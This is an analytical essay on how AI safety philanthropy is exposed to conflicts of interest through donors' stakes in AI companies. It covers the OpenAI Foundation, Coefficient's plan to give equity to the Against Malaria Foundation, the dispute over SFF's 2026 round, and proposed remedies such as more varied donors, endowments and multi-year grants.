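The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", which means preparing society for problems that AI causes. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, set no deadline for that sum. He expected the foundation to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on these two programmes and two others, which cover jobs and local communities. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the AI resilience programme.

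Taylor wrote that the AI model safety part of that programme would support independent testing, stronger industry standards, and basic research on preventing safety problems or detecting them early. The foundation has disclosed very little about the grants. The $130 million or more that it was finalising in June 2026 is for AI resilience, which also covers biological threats, computer security and the effects of AI on young people. Split equally among the four areas, that would give model safety about $33 million. Researchers can't apply for this money; Manifund found no application route for AI safety work in November.

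The foundation is awkwardly placed to fund independent tests, because its wealth would fall if a test showed that OpenAI's models were dangerous. An evaluator that refuses grants from AI companies has to decide whether to refuse them from a nonprofit that controls one. A public list of the foundation's grants would at least let readers see which evaluators have taken its money.

### What Moskovitz and Tallinn have done with their shares

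Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. If the nonprofit spends the proceeds on causes they choose, the money available for those causes still grows when Anthropic does well. Moskovitz's original fortune came from Facebook, now Meta, which builds its own AI models, so any Meta shares he has kept also give him a financial stake in AI.

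Tallinn was also an early investor in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. It is less clear what he has done with his Anthropic shares. Chen only suspects that both men's fortunes depend heavily on AI.

Giving away shares doesn't remove personal ties either. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes several such links. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

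### Shares for malaria nets

Coefficient sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or protection against biological threats, and investors normally get shares in return. In October 2026 it announced that it would give such shares directly to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets. It wants the arrangement to keep its AI policy work credibly independent, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

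Suppose Coefficient buys a tenth of the shares in a company that monitors AI agents. It also funds policy research, some of which recommends a law requiring companies to monitor their agents. If the law made the company worth $500 million, Coefficient's shares would be worth $50 million. Under the new arrangement, the malaria charity would own those shares instead.

Coefficient expects to make hundreds of millions of dollars of such investments before the end of 2027. Nobody knows what the shares will eventually be worth, and the charity doesn't expect any cash from them for some time.

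The arrangement applies only to future investments, and only "by default", so Coefficient can make exceptions. It doesn't cover the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz and Tuna gave away in 2025, any AI shares they still own, or the holdings of Coefficient's other donors. The exclusion of other donors' holdings will matter more if Coefficient attracts donors who work at AI companies, since they will soon have a great deal to give.

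Coefficient also keeps an indirect interest. Together with Good Ventures, it has promised $2 billion for GiveWell's expanded malaria grants in 2027 and 2028, so the two funders might need to spend less on bed nets if the shares did very well. But this is a much weaker reason to favour a company than owning part of it.

### Would these donors fund their companies' critics?

Transformer quoted an EA Forum reader who predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". On this view, they will fund safety tests, alignment research and moderate rules, but not campaigns to stop AI development. Transformer wrote that MIRI and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, were unlikely to get much of the money from Anthropic's shares. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it because Coefficient serves Anthropic's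 interests. Funders can also turn down such a group because they think its campaign won't work, and outsiders can't easily tell the two reasons apart.

Owning shares gives most employees less reason than it seems to avoid donations that could hurt their company. Suppose an employee has $10 million in Anthropic shares and gives $100,000 to a campaign for a halt that would make the shares worthless. If the gift raises the chance of a halt by one in a million, the employee loses an average of $10 in share value. The incentive is far stronger for a very large shareholder such as the Public Benefit Fund, which would lose an average of about $74,000 in share value from the same gift, or roughly three-quarters of the amount given.

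Employees' beliefs probably matter more than their shares. People who think nobody should build more powerful AI seldom take jobs at Anthropic, so its staff will tend to prefer research that assumes companies will keep building it. Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. Critics call this motivated reasoning, though someone with no shares could reach the same conclusion.

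A donor's willingness to fund work that could shrink or end Anthropic's business is a better test of independence from the company than support for regulation. Support for regulation is a poor test because Anthropic itself gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

Moskovitz gave $10 million to MIRI, which wants to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. But he had already given up his Anthropic shares, so the gift doesn't show whether he would have made it while he owned them. Tallinn's record is stronger evidence of independence if he still owns his Anthropic shares. His priorities for SFF include off-switches and committees that could veto AI projects, and he has offered at least $5 million towards a prize for starting safety inspections between frontier AI companies.

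Both men funded AI safety long before Anthropic existed, so Anthropic's employees may not behave like them. Some employees will choose charities themselves. Others will follow the advice of Coefficient or another adviser, which would leave the field's priorities much as they are.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, takes no donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies' executives and from people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it has generally been stricter in practice. In March 2026 Transformer found no published policy on such donations at MIRI, FAR.AI or the Center for AI Safety.

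Outside reviewers face the most direct conflict of interest. Anthropic's safety policy calls for reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky noted that its employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviews. A nonprofit that depended on those donations would have a reason to keep the company's staff happy, even without owning Anthropic shares.

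These ties can also damage an organisation's credibility even if they don't change what it writes. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that a United Nations panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. Those ties give readers a reason to doubt the panel's conclusions, though they don't prove that the panel softened them.

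### The dispute over SFF's 2026 round

A donor with no AI shares could still have too much influence if a field had few other donors. The dispute over SFF's main 2026 round, for example, was about who should decide on grants, not about anyone's shares.

When people applied to the round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had named Tallinn as the only donor and published his priorities as guidance. Moskovitz joined later and is paying almost half. SFF had expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million but recommended $63 million. The track for work that protects people's freedom received $31 million, about eight times SFF's highest estimate for it. Applicants benefited from the extra money, but they had written their proposals with only Tallinn and a much smaller budget in mind.

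The argument was about Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the rounds. It refused to process some grants that its evaluators had recommended. In September its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The company says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence. It also won't recommend work that would "foreseeably inflame and coarsen public AI discourse". The second rule is much harder to apply, because readers may disagree about whether a blunt campaign against AI companies is inflammatory or necessary.

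To help with disputed cases, the company had asked nine organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) names four of them: CHAI, FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and the Foundation for American Innovation. The other five chose to stay anonymous. The company at first told evaluators that the panel could approve or veto grants. It later said that this was a mistake and that the opinions were only advice. Ashkie took responsibility for the mistake.

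Although the panel only gives advice, it creates a conflict of interest. The company chose organisations that it had worked with or recommended for funding, and it prefers those active in the same area as the proposed grant. Some members may therefore judge groups that compete with them for money. Evaluators usually see only how many opinions were positive or negative, while the donors can see what each organisation wrote. That protects members from angry applicants, but a member that hopes for a grant has a reason to tell the donors what they want to hear.

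In October, SFF withdrew its recommendation to fund the researcher John Wentworth. Manifund reports that SFF objected to his public statements as contrary to its values. Wentworth kept an earlier speculation grant, but the donors would not pay the rest.

Donors are entitled to decide whom they support, but when two people pay for a whole round, a researcher who loses their approval may have few other funders to turn to, and others may become more careful about what they say in public. The 12 evaluators don't remove this risk, because the donors and the company can still overrule them.

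### Which remedies would help?

Having more donors would help a group most if their money came from different sources. Suppose a group has five donors, each with an independent 10% chance of stopping in a given year. The chance that all five stop in the same year is one in 100,000. But if all five made their money from AI shares and would stop giving after a crash, a 10% chance of a crash means a 10% chance of losing all five.

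Coefficient has asked for more funders to correct its blind spots. Lightcone Commons, which has decided its first grants, makes joining easier by letting funders take part in a round without committing money in advance. But Tallinn and Moskovitz were also among its first donors, so it will spread influence only as far as it attracts new ones.

Government money doesn't depend on a donor's shares, and a public agency can fund research that no company wants. But governments have their own interests, such as building a national AI industry, and their priorities can change after an election. The UK's Alignment Project also accepted company money and didn't open its promised second round on time. Public funding therefore works better as one of several sources than as a replacement for private donors.

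Astralis limits its ties to AI companies by refusing money from them and their employees. It also refuses money from governments and political parties active in AI policy, and says that none of its donors dominates. By August 2026 it had mobilised more than $60 million that year, which suggests that a strict rule needn't keep a funder small.

But the rule, as Manifund describes it, doesn't mention investors, so it might allow a gift from someone who owns billions of dollars of AI shares but has never worked for an AI company. A ban on all AI shares would be too strict, since anyone with an ordinary stock market fund owns some. A funder could ask donors to disclose their AI shares and refuse gifts from those with more than, say, a tenth of their wealth in one AI company.

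An endowment gives a research group the most freedom, because the group can live on investment income without seeking new grants. But a group that spends 4% of its endowment a year would need about $190 million to cover MIRI's 2025 spending of $7.66 million. The group would spend only about a fifth of that money in the first five years, so an endowment is a poor choice for donors who think those years will matter most. A group that no longer needs donors can also carry on with a failed plan for a long time.

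Paying for several years in advance is a cheaper compromise. About $38 million would cover five years of spending at MIRI's 2025 level, and Open Philanthropy twice gave CHAI five-year grants. An Anthropic employee could fund such a grant with shares. If the recipient sold the shares immediately, a later fall in Anthropic's share price couldn't affect the recipient's budget. If the donor also had no right to take the money back, they couldn't punish the recipient for criticising Anthropic until the five years were over.
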